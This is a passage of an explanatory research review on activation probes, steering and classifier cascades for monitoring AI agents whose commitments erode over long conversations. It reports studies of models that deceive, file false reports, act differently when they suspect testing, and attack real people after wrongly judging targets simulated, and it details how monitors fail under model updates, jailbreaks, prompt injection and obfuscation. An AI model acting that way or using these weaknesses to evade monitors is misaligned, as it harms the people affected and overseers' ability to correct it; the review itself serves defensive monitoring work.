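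Varied styles may not help with a new subject or a new kind of deception. The same study found that probes transferred poorly between domains, and traced this to differences in how the model represents deception in each domain rather than to the choice of layer. A probe may also have learned the topic instead of the behaviour. Apollo Research found that one of its deception probes gave much lower scores to ordinary replies unrelated to deception, and suggested that the probe might partly detect text about deception. A similar probe for erosion might flag erosion whenever a user discusses the agent's rules.

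Anthropic found that detectors other than probes have the same weakness. Its researchers got open models to lie in 12 settings, then fine-tuned them to answer whether they had lied. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on kinds of lie included in training but was only about 0.70 to 0.75 on kinds left out. Larger models given only a prompt often did better than these detectors. Natarajan, Jain and Arora (2026) recommend building specialised probes for specific threats instead of one that detects all deception. That seems sensible for commitments too. An operator could run one probe for unauthorised emails and another for abandoned safety checks, though each would add false alarms.

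Some probes transfer well. In *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), probes that predicted whether a model's code was correct stayed well above chance on another benchmark, and occasionally did better there than on the one used for training. *Legible Failures* (2026) examined errors in which a model links an obligation to the wrong entity, much as an agent might remember a rule but apply it to the wrong client. In all six models tested, a frozen probe detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did, even when the vocabulary, filler text or amount of interfering material was new. Only one of these changed at a time, so a failure would have shown which kind of data was missing.

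### From synthetic data to real traffic

Privacy rules or a shortage of real failures may force developers to train a detector on artificial conversations. Goodfire did this when it built a detector of personal information for the Japanese technology company Rakuten. The detector had to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in English and Japanese messages to Rakuten's AI agents. Goodfire couldn't train on real customers' details and had no access to Rakuten's production data, so it trained only on text written by a language model.

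Goodfire compared probes on raw activations with probes on sparse autoencoder features, both taken from Llama 3.1 8B. The feature-based probes lost considerably less accuracy on real messages, and Rakuten deployed them. Earlier studies had mostly found that such features gave no advantage or made transfer worse. Goodfire suggests several reasons for the difference, including a larger shift in the data, a smaller autoencoder and the Japanese text. Probes on raw activations did better in English-only tests on the training distribution, so builders have reason to try both.

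A fine-tuned text classifier built on a much smaller model did as well as the feature-based probes when a detection had to match the personal information exactly, and better when a partial match counted. The result is therefore good evidence that a probe can still work on real traffic, but not that the task requires activations. Goodfire's main argument for probes is that adding new ones requires few extra resources.

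Goodfire also tested on an intermediate set, which mixed ordinary synthetic messages with ones that copied the format and class balance of production data. Such a set helps builders find formatting problems before they have real examples. Real examples of erosion are much harder to label than personal information. A person can mark a phone number after reading one message, but may have to read dozens of turns to decide when an agent gave up a rule.

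### When the operator updates the model

Updating a model can move the information that a probe reads, even if the incoming conversations stay the same. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, froze them and tested them again after common updates to the models. Some updates were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with less precision so that it takes fewer computing resources to run. Others used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training only a small addition to its weights, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantised model.

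Quantisation reduced AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of the tests and never pushed it below 0.70, the level at which Duan considered a probe unusable. Fine-tuning caused drops this large in 43% of the LoRA tests and 54% of the QLoRA tests. About 14% of the probes became unusable after either kind of fine-tuning. The next table combines all the updates and shows that some monitors were much more fragile than others.

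| What the probe detects | Median AUROC before the update | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC fell below 0.70 | Median fall in cases caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | 57.1% | 28.4% | 6.7 points |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | 35.9% | 4.3% | 10.0 points |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | 21.0% | 4.0% | 11.7 points |
| Requests the model should refuse | 0.993 | 7.9% | 0.0% | 3.3 points |

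AUROC understates the damage that a model update does to some monitors, so an operator who checks only AUROC could miss it. The high-stakes probe's median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but the share of cases it caught at a 1% false positive rate fell by 11.7 percentage points. In a small follow-up test, AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes that read the response and by 0.030 for probes that read the prompt, so a monitor that averages over each reply may need more frequent checks.

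Duan ran 720 tests on LoRA, but they covered only three fine-tuned versions of each of two models, with different monitors, layers and training samples, so the percentages are less precise than 720 independent tests would make them. The totals also include layers that a builder might never choose. The contrast between quantisation and fine-tuning is large enough to trust, but the 43% figure may not apply to another model.

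In most cases, fine-tuning had moved the signal without destroying it. Probes retrained on the updated model typically recovered 98% of the loss. Duan also found a cheaper repair that needs no labels. The operator runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a map $A$ that turns each new activation $h'$ back into something close to the old one. The original probe then reads

$$r=w\cdot(Ah')+b.$$

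All 111 stale probes passed Duan's repair test, which required them to recover only half of their lost AUROC. Typical results were much better. The personal-information probes, for example, had an AUROC of 0.855 before the update and between 0.853 and 0.861 after repair. Maps fitted to shuffled pairs made the probes worse, so the repair depended on matching each new activation with the old one for the same prompt.

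This repair could cause a probe to miss the erosion it is meant to detect. Duan's monitors detect properties of the prompt, such as whether a message contains a phone number, so the old labels remain correct after the update. Erosion depends on the model's behaviour, which the update can change. If the old model kept its rule in a conversation where the updated model starts to abandon it, a map fitted on that conversation would learn to turn the new model's activations into those of a model that kept the rule, and the probe would miss the erosion. The operator should therefore fit the map only on conversations where both models behave the same way, then test the repaired probe on newly labelled conversations from the updated model.

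Duan also predicted which probes would fail, using information available before the update, such as each probe's layer and how clearly the probe separated its training examples. Retesting the 30% of probes ranked most at risk found up to 38 percentage points more of the failures than simpler ways of choosing which probes to retest. This could save time for an operator with hundreds of probes, but an operator with only a few should retest them all after every fine-tuning.

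### Moving a probe to a different model

Replacing a model is a harder case, because two models may have activations of different sizes and no shared training history. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, worked out when a probe should have a counterpart in another model. They proved that, under standard assumptions, two models with the same output scores for every input have final-layer activations that differ only by an invertible linear map and a shift, $h'=Ah+c$. A linear probe then has an exact equivalent in the second model:

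$$w'=A^{-\top}w,\qquad b'=b-w\cdot A^{-1}c,$$

so that $w'\cdot h'+b'=w\cdot h+b$. Real models don't agree on every output, although Lee and Kondor also proved approximate versions. The theorem concerns the last layer, while many monitors read middle layers, where it gives no guarantee.

Lee and Kondor also showed that the builder only has to align the directions the probes read between the models, which for five linear probes means at most five independent directions rather than the whole activation. They used this to move safety monitors from Qwen-7B to Mistral-7B without any labelled examples from Mistral, though the experiment also revealed gaps in what the alignment covered.

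The builder should compare the probe's readings on the same texts in both models, as well as checking that the activations match overall. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) warns that a linear map between two models can give a high cosine similarity without recovering the part of the activation that a probe uses. If that part accounts for 1% of an activation's squared length, a map that loses all of it and nothing else still has a cosine similarity of 0.995.

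The problem with repairing an erosion probe is more serious here, because two unrelated models will often behave differently in the same conversation. A builder can avoid moving the probe by running it on a separate model that never changes, as Goodfire did. But that probe reads only the separate model's activations, so it can't detect anything that appears solely in the monitored model's activations.

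### Simulated erosion and suspicion of being tested

Most training data for an erosion probe will come from simulations, and models increasingly suspect it when they are in one. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. In AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

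Suspicion may also affect what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's analysis of the same model's activations. In 43% of the audit transcripts, a judge concluded that an internal representation of being tested had shaped a concrete choice by the model, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. cheema points out that Anthropic says little about how large the effect on behaviour was, or whether it made the model safer or less safe.

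This could damage an erosion probe in two ways. A model that suspects a test might keep a rule it would drop in ordinary use, so the simulations would contain too few realistic failures. And if the examples of erosion come from simulations while the committed examples come from real traffic, the probe may learn to detect suspicion of a test instead of erosion. Taking both sets of examples from the same source fixes only the second problem.

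A model's suspicion can also be wrong. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5, during a cybersecurity evaluation, tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. In reconstructions of the incident, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A builder should therefore keep such examples in the training data, because a model in real use may reason the same way.

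A builder can check for part of this problem without real cases of erosion by comparing the probe's readings on harmless simulated conversations and harmless real ones, matched by task and turn. No commitment is failing in either group, so if the readings differ, the probe is responding to something about the simulation. Equal readings would be reassuring, but they wouldn't show that erosion itself looks the same in both settings.

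### Held-out sets to pass before use

The builder should freeze the probe, the pooling rule and the alarm threshold before running these tests, and change one thing at a time where possible. Each test set also has to be large enough to limit the uncertainty in the false positive rate. If a monitor raises no false alarms in $n$ independent harmless conversations, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about $3/n$. Ruling out rates above about 5% therefore takes 60 such conversations, and ruling out rates above about 1% takes 300.

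No fixed set of tests covers deliberate evasion, because determined adversaries can defeat a probe. Training a model against a probe may also teach the model to hide what the probe reads, as Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Obfuscation Atlas*.

| Held-out set | What the monitor should achieve |
|---|---|
| Harmless real conversations as long as any it will monitor | An acceptable false positive rate per conversation, and readings that don't rise or fall with length |
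| Long contexts with one short breach near the start, in the middle or at the end | A similar miss rate at each position and on short inputs |
| Conversations that erode slowly, with harmless ones that follow a similar path | An alarm before the decisive step, at a false positive rate fixed in advance |
| Styles, formats and languages absent from training | Miss and false positive rates close to those on familiar text |
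| One subject or kind of breach left out of training, repeated for each | Better results than a text-only baseline trained on the same examples |
| Conversations in which the model has taken on another persona or a false position | Readings that keep their original meaning |
| New conversations from each fine-tuned, quantised or replacement model, labelled from that model's own output | Error rates close to those before the change, at the original threshold |
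| Harmless simulated conversations matched with harmless real ones | No consistent difference in readings |
| Real breaches kept out of training, however few | Alarms early enough for the operator to act |

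## Correcting the model after an alarm

When erosion is rare, most alarms may be false. An operator therefore has to consider how a response to an alarm affects harmless conversations, as well as how well it restores eroded commitments.

### What a false alarm costs

| Response | What happens | Cost when the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Log the alarm | The conversation continues, and someone may review it later | Almost nothing, but logging a true alarm prevents no harm |
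| Ask a stronger classifier | A slower model checks the text before the next action | Delay and computing time |
| Restate the rule | Software inserts a reminder | A few tokens, and perhaps an overcautious reply |
| Restart from a clean context | The model continues from its instructions and a short summary | Lost details and progress |
| Steer | Software alters the activations while the model writes | A worse reply, or even a harmful one that would otherwise have been fine |
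| Stop | The reply or task ends | An unfinished task |
| Call a person | A reviewer reads the transcript and decides | The reviewer's time, a wait, and some of the user's privacy |

To counter drift in a model's manner, Ding and colleagues inserted one short exchange that reminded the model of its identity and demonstrated the right style of answer. This restored the original manner in nearly all the models they measured, with no detectable decay over the turns tested. Compaction did not reliably restore it. But results with placebo exchanges suggested that the insertion mostly works as a general reset of tone, so the study doesn't show that a reminder gets a model to follow a rule it has broken. A reminder takes little effort, so it is reasonable to try first, but the operator should still check the model's next action, because a model can restate its rule and still break it.

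Restarting removes the text that may be causing the problem, but also text that the agent needs. When Ding and colleagues had models continue the same coding task, those with the drifted history made more accurate tool calls, probably because the history contained useful details about the task.

### Three ways to steer

The simplest kind of steering adds a multiple of a direction $v$ to the activation $h$ at one or more layers:

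$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of this addition. Conditional steering makes the addition only when some condition holds, such as a probe's reading crossing its alarm threshold. But a conversation that barely crosses the threshold is steered as strongly as one far beyond it.

Activation capping, which Lu and colleagues introduced, adjusts the push to the size of the problem. For a direction $v$ of length one and a floor $\tau$, the update is

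$$h'=h-v\,\min(v\cdot h-\tau,\;0).$$

Suppose the floor is 5. If the projection $v\cdot h$ is 2, the minimum is $-3$, so the update adds 3 along the direction and raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 6, the minimum is 0 and the activation doesn't change. Adding a fixed $3v$ would also raise the first projection to 5, but would raise the second to 9. A projection of 4.9 rises by only 0.1, so capping does little when the projection is just below the floor.

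The builder has to scale the direction to length one before using this formula. If $v$ had length 2 and $v\cdot h$ were 2, the update would add $3v$ and raise $v\cdot h$ to 14 instead of 5.

### Choosing a direction to push along

A builder who already has a probe might steer along its weights. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether the best direction for reading a concept is also the best for changing it. They used three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. Their directions came from the family

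$$w_\lambda\propto(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_0),$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the mean activations of the two classes, $\Sigma$ describes how widely examples scatter within a class, and $I$ is the identity matrix. A large $\lambda$ gives the difference of means. A small one gives less weight to dimensions with a lot of scatter, as logistic regression does.

The best directions for steering were closer to the difference of means than the best directions for reading in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer. The directions were compared at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally, so none could do better just by being applied more strongly. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) describes cases in which steering along a probe's direction had no effect at any strength tested. A builder should therefore choose the steering direction separately from the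 probe's direction, starting with the difference of means, and judge it by the model's output.

Steering also changes behaviour it isn't aimed at. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three open models towards one behaviour at a time and had another model score 67 behaviours. Steering one behaviour significantly changed about 22 to 33 others on average, depending on the model. The median change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for steering in random directions.

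The cosine similarity between directions doesn't reliably predict these side effects. It explained at most 19% of the variation, and steering along a direction with a low cosine to the refusal direction could still change refusals. A builder who steers an agent back to its rule therefore needs to retest the agent's other safety behaviour with steering on.

### Capping on the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues set the floor for the Assistant Axis using projections from 912,000 replies in which the models played roles or acted as the default assistant. They tried four percentiles, and the 25th best balanced safety and capability. Capping a single layer wasn't enough to be useful. The best settings covered 8 layers in Qwen 3 32B (46 to 53 of 64) and 16 in Llama 3.3 70B (56 to 71 of 80).

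With these settings, the models gave nearly 60% fewer harmful replies to 1,100 jailbreak prompts that assigned them a persona. Without capping, such jailbreaks had succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the study's three models, so a 60% cut would still leave about a quarter to a third of attempts working. Scores on four benchmarks, covering instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence, stayed roughly the same.

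The researchers chose the layers and the floor using these same tests, so capping may do somewhat worse on new prompts. None of the four benchmarks measures creative writing or harmless role-play, where pulling the model back to its usual manner could do the most damage.

The 25th percentile was also close to the default assistant's average projection. If the assistant's replies are spread evenly around that average, about half of them fall below the floor. Capping would then make frequent small changes to ordinary conversations, not just to those that go wrong. The benchmark scores suggest that these changes do little harm on ordinary tasks.

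Lu and colleagues also replayed their case studies with the same user messages but with capping on. Qwen still played the information broker, but it refused unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. In another conversation, it no longer encouraged a user's belief that they had awakened an AI. Llama recognised signs of suicidal distress that it had previously missed.

The software capped activations throughout these replays, so the results show that capping can prevent a conversation from going bad, but not that it can correct one that already has. If a monitor switched capping on at turn 10, the context would already contain nine turns of uncapped replies. The user messages in the replays also stayed the same, whereas real users would have responded to the new replies.

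### Steering an agent only after an alarm

Li and colleagues steered only the runs in which their detector predicted a false report, which were 264 of the 500 test runs. For each kind of task, they subtracted the mean activation of deceptive runs from that of honest runs, then averaged these differences so that no kind of task would dominate. After an alarm, they added twice this average to the activations at every layer as the agent continued writing, and left the earlier context unchanged.

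| Outcome without steering | Runs flagged | Honest with steering | Deceptive with steering | Unusable with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 216 | 121 | 88 | 7 |
| Honest | 48 | 35 | 13 | 0 |

Over the whole test set, the share of deceptive runs fell from 50% to 27%, but 13 runs that would have been honest became deceptive when the researchers pushed them towards honesty. These runs may have been so close to going either way that any disturbance could have tipped them. Li and colleagues compared steered outcomes only with unsteered ones, so we can't tell how many of the 121 corrections a random push would also have achieved. They also chose the steering strength using test set results, so those results may be slightly better than they would be on new runs.

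Now suppose the same rates apply to 10,000 runs, of which 1% would be deceptive. There are then 100 deceptive runs and 9,900 honest ones:

$$\text{corrected}=100\times\frac{121}{250}\approx48,\qquad \text{spoiled}=9{,}900\times\frac{13}{250}\approx515.$$

Steering would correct 48 of the 100 deceptive runs and make about 3 unusable, but it would also make 515 other runs deceptive, raising the number of deceptive runs to about 564. It would correct more runs than it made deceptive only if more than 9.7% of runs would have been deceptive without steering.

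The assumption that the rates carry over may be too pessimistic, because every honest test run included an obstacle that the agent could have hidden. The share of flagged honest runs that steering spoils is also uncertain, because it is based on only 48 runs and could plausibly be from 17% to 41%. But even at 17%, steering would spoil about 315 runs.

Better steering alone would not solve this problem. Even if it corrected every deceptive run the detector flagged, it would save only 86, far fewer than it spoiled. For rare events, reducing the damage from false alarms matters much more. Suppose a stronger classifier checked the flagged runs first, clearing 95% of the honest ones and confirming 90% of the deceptive ones. Steering only the runs it did not clear would then correct about 44 runs and spoil about 26.

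Sadeghi and Becker also tested steering after an alarm, to get models to answer "I don't know" to trivia questions they would get wrong. They wanted to keep at least 80% of the benefit on errors the model was unsure about, while losing at most half as many correct answers. Only one of the three models met both targets. Even without a probe to select questions, steering raised the rate of "I don't know" by 18 to 44 percentage points on uncertain errors, but by only 2 to 5 points on confident ones.

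### Letting a language model set the strength

Luo and colleagues chose a new steering strength for every flagged step. Their steering vector has a 1 in each of the ten dimensions that matter most to the probe and a 0 everywhere else. This vector omits the sign of the probe's weights, so they looked at training examples to decide which direction to steer.

When the probe raises an alarm, a language model (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) tries about eight steering strengths per flagged step. It reads the action the agent would take at each strength, scores it for safety and usefulness, and keeps the best one. The table shows how often agents went ahead with a harmful action, in percent. The last column gives the share of steered outputs that were repetitive or cut off.

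| Agent | No intervention | Written reminder | Random direction | Probe-based steering | Garbled output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8 | 47.6 | 40.0 | 16.7 | 28.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 91.3 | 82.6 | 30.4 | 4.4 | 13.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.9 | 64.3 | – | 14.3 | 14.3 |

Averaged over the three agents, steering cut harmful actions from 86% to 12% but raised garbled output from 2% to 18.5%. Some of the apparent safety gain may come from agents that could no longer write a working command. The test sets also seem small, since Gemma's percentages are all multiples of 1/14.

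A random direction, given the same search for the best strength, achieved well over half of the reduction in both Llama and Qwen. Much of the benefit may therefore come from disturbing the agent and letting a judge choose among several attempts, rather than from the probe's direction.

The judge also makes steering less necessary. It reads the agent's original action first, so an operator could use it to block harmful actions without steering. This test counted refusals as successes, so blocking would probably have scored as well as steering, without garbling the output.

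Steering is more useful if the agent can go on to do legitimate work. In the test with malicious instructions in a tool's output, where the probe had been unreliable, steering reduced the attack's success rate from 86.7% to 6.7%. No output was garbled, and some agents returned to the user's original task. With the whole system running, agents still completed 93.4% of the harmless tasks they could complete without it.

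Pushing the other way turned all 16 of Llama's clear refusals into harmful actions. This is good evidence that the direction affects behaviour, but it also shows how dangerous the wrong sign would be. A builder can't choose the sign once and keep it, because Lampinen and colleagues found that a long conversation can reverse the effect of steering.

### Steering over many turns

In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering lasts over ten turns. They steered three models towards one of two competing values, such as self-direction or security, while another language model played a user who argued for the same value or the opposite one. Both values were acceptable, so the study measures how well steering holds under pressure from a user rather than how well it keeps a model from breaking a rule.

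Two of the four methods used text: a fixed system prompt, and a reminder that the software inserted whenever a judge detected drift. The other two added a vector to the activations, either at constant strength or at a strength that decreased as the activation moved towards the target:

$$\alpha'=\frac{\alpha}{1+e^{v\cdot h}}$$

When the assistant and the user pushed in opposite directions, the model usually favoured the value it had preferred from the start (39 of 48 comparisons). The effect of system prompts often faded. For example, Llama-3.1-8B was prompted to favour power over universalism (concern for everyone's welfare), but it had returned to favouring universalism by turn 7, even though the user agreed with the prompt. Reminders after detected drift kept it favouring power throughout, but they did no better than a fixed prompt when the choice was between self-direction and security.

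The effect of steering the activations faded less, but steering often made the models repeat themselves endlessly. When Qwen3-14B was steered towards security and the user agreed, the average coherence of its replies was 25 out of 100 with the constant vector and 46 with the variable one, compared with about 84 without intervention. Steering the same model towards self-direction left coherence at 84 or above. A method that works for one commitment may therefore make the text incoherent for another.

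Steering can work better with a cleaner direction. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) removed the parts of a direction that also vary in examples of other concepts, such as topic and writing style. They then steered Qwen3-8B for 20 turns and measured the share of replies that were fluent and expressed the intended concept. With an ordinary difference-of-means direction, that share fell from 36% to 10%, mostly because of repetition. It fell from 91% to 71% with a system prompt and from 93% to 80% with the cleaned direction. The follow-up questions were neutral, so the result shows that steering can last for 20 turns, but not that it can withstand a user who pushes against it.

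Steering more often doesn't necessarily help. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) tested steering on 512 problems, once or repeatedly during the model's reasoning. Repeated steering changed more answers, but mainly increased the number that got worse.

### Reading the probe after steering

Steering changes the number that the monitor relies on. If a probe with weights $w$ and offset $b$ reads the activation just after the software adds $\alpha v$, its reading becomes

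$$w\cdot(h+\alpha v)+b=(w\cdot h+b)+\alpha\,w\cdot v.$$

Steering shifts the probe's reading by $\alpha\,w\cdot v$ whether or not the model behaves any better. If activations are capped at a floor of 5, a probe that reads the same direction immediately afterwards can never give a reading below 5, so an alarm set at 4 would never go off. Li and colleagues report that steering moved activations towards those of honest runs. We would expect this after adding the difference between honest and deceptive runs, so only the change in the agent's behaviour is evidence that steering worked.

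Subtracting $\alpha\,w\cdot v$ removes the direct shift but not the indirect ones, because attention carries the effects of steering from earlier tokens to later ones. Liscio and colleagues avoided this by running the conversation through the model again after each reply, without steering, and applying the probe to that run. This shows how the unsteered model represents the conversation so far, which could help an operator decide when to switch steering off. But this method can still miss a serious failure. In the conversations where Qwen's coherence averaged 25, the probe's measure of Qwen's values hardly changed from the first turn to the last.

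With capping, a builder could also record how much the software adds at the first capped layer. In the earlier example, adding 3 means the projection would otherwise have been 2. If the software adds more at each turn, the commitment may still be eroding even though the capped reading looks steady. The researchers didn't test this as a monitor.

Steering also leaves the earlier rule-breaking turns in the context. The model may therefore break its rule again once steering stops, much as some models in Menon and colleagues' study continued another agent's drift. The operator can delete the rule-breaking turns or restart from a summary, but should check that the summary still includes the rule.

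After any correction, the monitor needs a new baseline, and a cumulative sum should restart from zero. The old threshold may no longer fit, since it was set using conversations without the correction. The builder should set a new threshold using harmless conversations that received the same correction.

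## The cost of monitoring every turn

A monitor has to run on every conversation to catch the few in which a commitment erodes, so even a small cost per turn adds up. Computation is usually the smallest expense for a probe, and labelling and human review cost far more.

### Counting operations

A language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition, so a model with 70 billion parameters performs about 140 billion operations per token. A linear probe on one layer computes a dot product. If each activation has 8,192 numbers, as in Llama 3.3 70B, this takes about 16,000 operations, roughly one ten-millionth as many as the model performs.

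A text monitor has to process the conversation itself. Suppose a conversation has 100 turns of 500 tokens, or 50,000 tokens in all. A monitor that rereads the whole history at every turn reads

$$500\,(1+2+\dots+100)=500\times5{,}050=2{,}525{,}000$$

tokens, about 50 times the length of the conversation. If it keeps a key-value cache, it only has to process the 500 new tokens each turn, but the operator then needs memory to hold a second cache for every open conversation.

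The table's figures for this conversation use the operation counts that McKenzie and colleagues give for Llama models. They leave out the part of attention's computation that grows with length.

| What runs over the 100 turns | Operations | Share of the 70B model's own work |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on one layer | 8 × 10⁸ | 0.00001% |
| Linear probe on all 80 layers | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 0.0009% |
| 1B text monitor with a cache | 1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.4% |
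| 8B text monitor with a cache | 8 × 10¹⁴ | 11% |
| 1B text monitor that rereads everything | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 72% |
| 8B text monitor that rereads everything | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 577% |

Without a cache, the 8B monitor uses almost six times as much computation as the much larger model it monitors. Any comparison of the computation used by a probe and a text monitor therefore depends on whether the text monitor had a cache.

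Probes add more time than their operation counts suggest, because the software also has to copy activations and start extra computations on the chip. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) measured a delay of 0.69 milliseconds for a probe that read every layer of Llama 3.3 70B at the last token of the prompt. That delay is negligible once per prompt. If the software repeated it for every generated token, and each token took 50 milliseconds to generate, it would add 1.4% to the generation time, which is over a thousand times the probe's share of the operations.

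Better engineering can reduce the overhead of monitoring. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group, describes a probe that scores every token for harmful requests, unsafe replies and made-up content. The probe added less than 0.5% to the cost of serving the model. Probes also use less memory than separate guard models. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model needed 6.5 to 7.0 GB with a probe attached and 8.0 to 22.8 GB with a separate guard model.

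### How a cascade saves money

A cascade runs a cheap classifier on everything and passes only doubtful cases to an expensive one. If the first stage costs $C_1$ per case, the second costs $C_2$, and the first passes on a share $f$ of cases, the average cost is

$$C=C_1+f\,C_2.$$

With a probe as the first stage, $C_1$ is close to zero and the cost depends almost entirely on $f$. But the second stage checks only what the probe escalates, so if the probe escalates 70% of eroding conversations, even a perfect second stage can't catch more than 70% of them.

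Cunningham and colleagues (2025) compared several first stages for a two-stage cascade that detects requests about biological weapons. A probe with a moving average performed about as well as separately trained models that used between 2% and 9% as much computation as the main model. A monitor made by retraining only the main model's last layer used an estimated 4% and performed better than the probe, close to the level of a separate model that used 25%. With either the probe or the retrained layer as the first stage, the cascade used less than a tenth of the computation needed to run the second stage on everything, with no significant loss of performance. The computation figures are illustrative because Anthropic keeps its models' architecture confidential.

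McKenzie and colleagues built a cascade to detect high-stakes conversations. Their probe on Llama 3.3 70B had an average AUROC above 0.91 on six datasets unlike its training data, comparable to that of text classifiers with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The cascade sent the cases with probe scores closest to the median to a language model and averaged the two scores. Using a fine-tuned 8B model on 40% of cases worked as well as using it on all of them.

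The median rule suited their test sets because half the examples were high-stakes, which put the median reading near the boundary between the classes. It would work badly for detecting erosion. When nearly all turns are harmless, the median reading comes from a typical harmless turn, so the rule would send the most ordinary turns for a second check. It makes more sense to send the turns whose readings look most like erosion.

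### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ (January 2026) is a cascade that stops Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads activations from all layers as Claude writes. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the prompt and the reply. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45.

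Cunningham and colleagues ran the system for a month as a shadow deployment on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, classifying exchanges without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The second stage therefore cleared about 99% of the escalated exchanges.

The system used about 40 times less computation than Anthropic's baseline, a single text classifier that read every exchange, and about 8 times less than an earlier cascade without probes. The first stage of that cascade was a language model that used about a third as much computation per exchange as the second stage and passed on about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore used about $0.33+0.10=0.43$ times the computation of running the second stage on every exchange. With a probe that uses almost no computation and passes on 5.5% of traffic, the figure is about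 0.055.

According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system would add roughly 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4 traffic. The refusal rate comes from a different model, Sonnet 4.5. The same second stage would probably add a larger percentage to a smaller model's computation.

Anthropic also describes the refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% of its first-generation system, to about 0.05%. The paper's comparison table shows less improvement. It lists 0.073% for the previous generation and 0.036% for the cascade without probes, so adding the probe reduced compute but may have slightly increased refusals. The new system resisted attacks best. In about 198,000 attempts, hired attackers found one serious vulnerability, and none found a method that worked on all eight test questions.

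Besides saving compute, the probe complemented the text classifier. Their scores on jailbreak attempts were less correlated than those of two text classifiers, so averaging them worked better than averaging the scores of two text classifiers. But the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific questions than the text classifiers did, so it still needed the second stage.

### The Gemini cascade

The cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested on Gemini applies two thresholds to a probe's score. It classifies a prompt as harmless if the score is below the lower threshold and as a cyberattack request if the score is above the upper one. Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the prompts in between. The cascade had a lower weighted test error than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost.

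A cascade can be more accurate than its second stage alone when the two classifiers make different mistakes. Here the probe classified the cases where its score was extreme, including some that Flash would have got wrong. The gain in accuracy is much less well established than the cost saving, because the error bars overlap widely and the researchers found the best operating point by comparing thresholds on the test data.

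The paper gives inconsistent figures for how often the cascade used Flash, with 8% of prompts in the main text and about 3% in an appendix. If all prompts cost the same, 8% would cut the cost to about a twelfth and 3% to about a thirty-third, so the lower figure fits the claimed fiftieth better. The study informed Google's deployment of probes in Gemini to detect cyberattack requests, but it is unclear from the paper whether the deployed version includes the cascade.

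Both companies' systems detect misuse. A probe for erosion would need the same amount of compute, because a dot product takes the same number of operations whatever the weights represent. The systems' accuracy figures don't apply to erosion, though, because an agent can abandon a rule in messages that all look harmless, and nobody has measured how often a second stage would correctly clear or confirm an alarm about erosion.

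### Cascades in long conversations

The second stage can also take more compute in long conversations. A text classifier may need the whole history to detect whether an agent has abandoned a rule from turn 1, and if it hasn't run on that conversation before, it has no cached computation to reuse.

Suppose a probe escalates 5.5% of turns at random in the 100-turn conversation above, and the second stage rereads the history each time. It then reads

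$$0.055\times2{,}525{,}000\approx139{,}000$$

tokens on average, almost three times the length of the conversation. Running the same classifier on every turn with a cache would take only 50,000. With $n$ turns of equal length, the cascade is cheaper only if it escalates fewer than $2/(n+1)$ of them, which is about 2% for 100 turns.

Even with a cache kept after the first escalation, the second stage would read about 83% of the conversation on average, because some turn near the end is likely to trigger an escalation. The cascade saves much more if escalations cluster in a few conversations, since the second stage then never reads most of the others. A builder should therefore measure the share of conversations escalated as well as the share of turns. The second stage could also read only the rule, the latest turns and a summary, but the summary might omit the evidence.

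### Access to activations

A company that uses a closed model through an API receives the model's text but not its activations. It can run an open model over the transcript and probe that model's activations, as Goodfire did for Rakuten, but this costs as much as a text monitor of the same size. The closed model's developer could return a probe's reading with each reply without releasing the activations, but the customer would then depend on the developer to choose which property to probe for and to maintain the probe.

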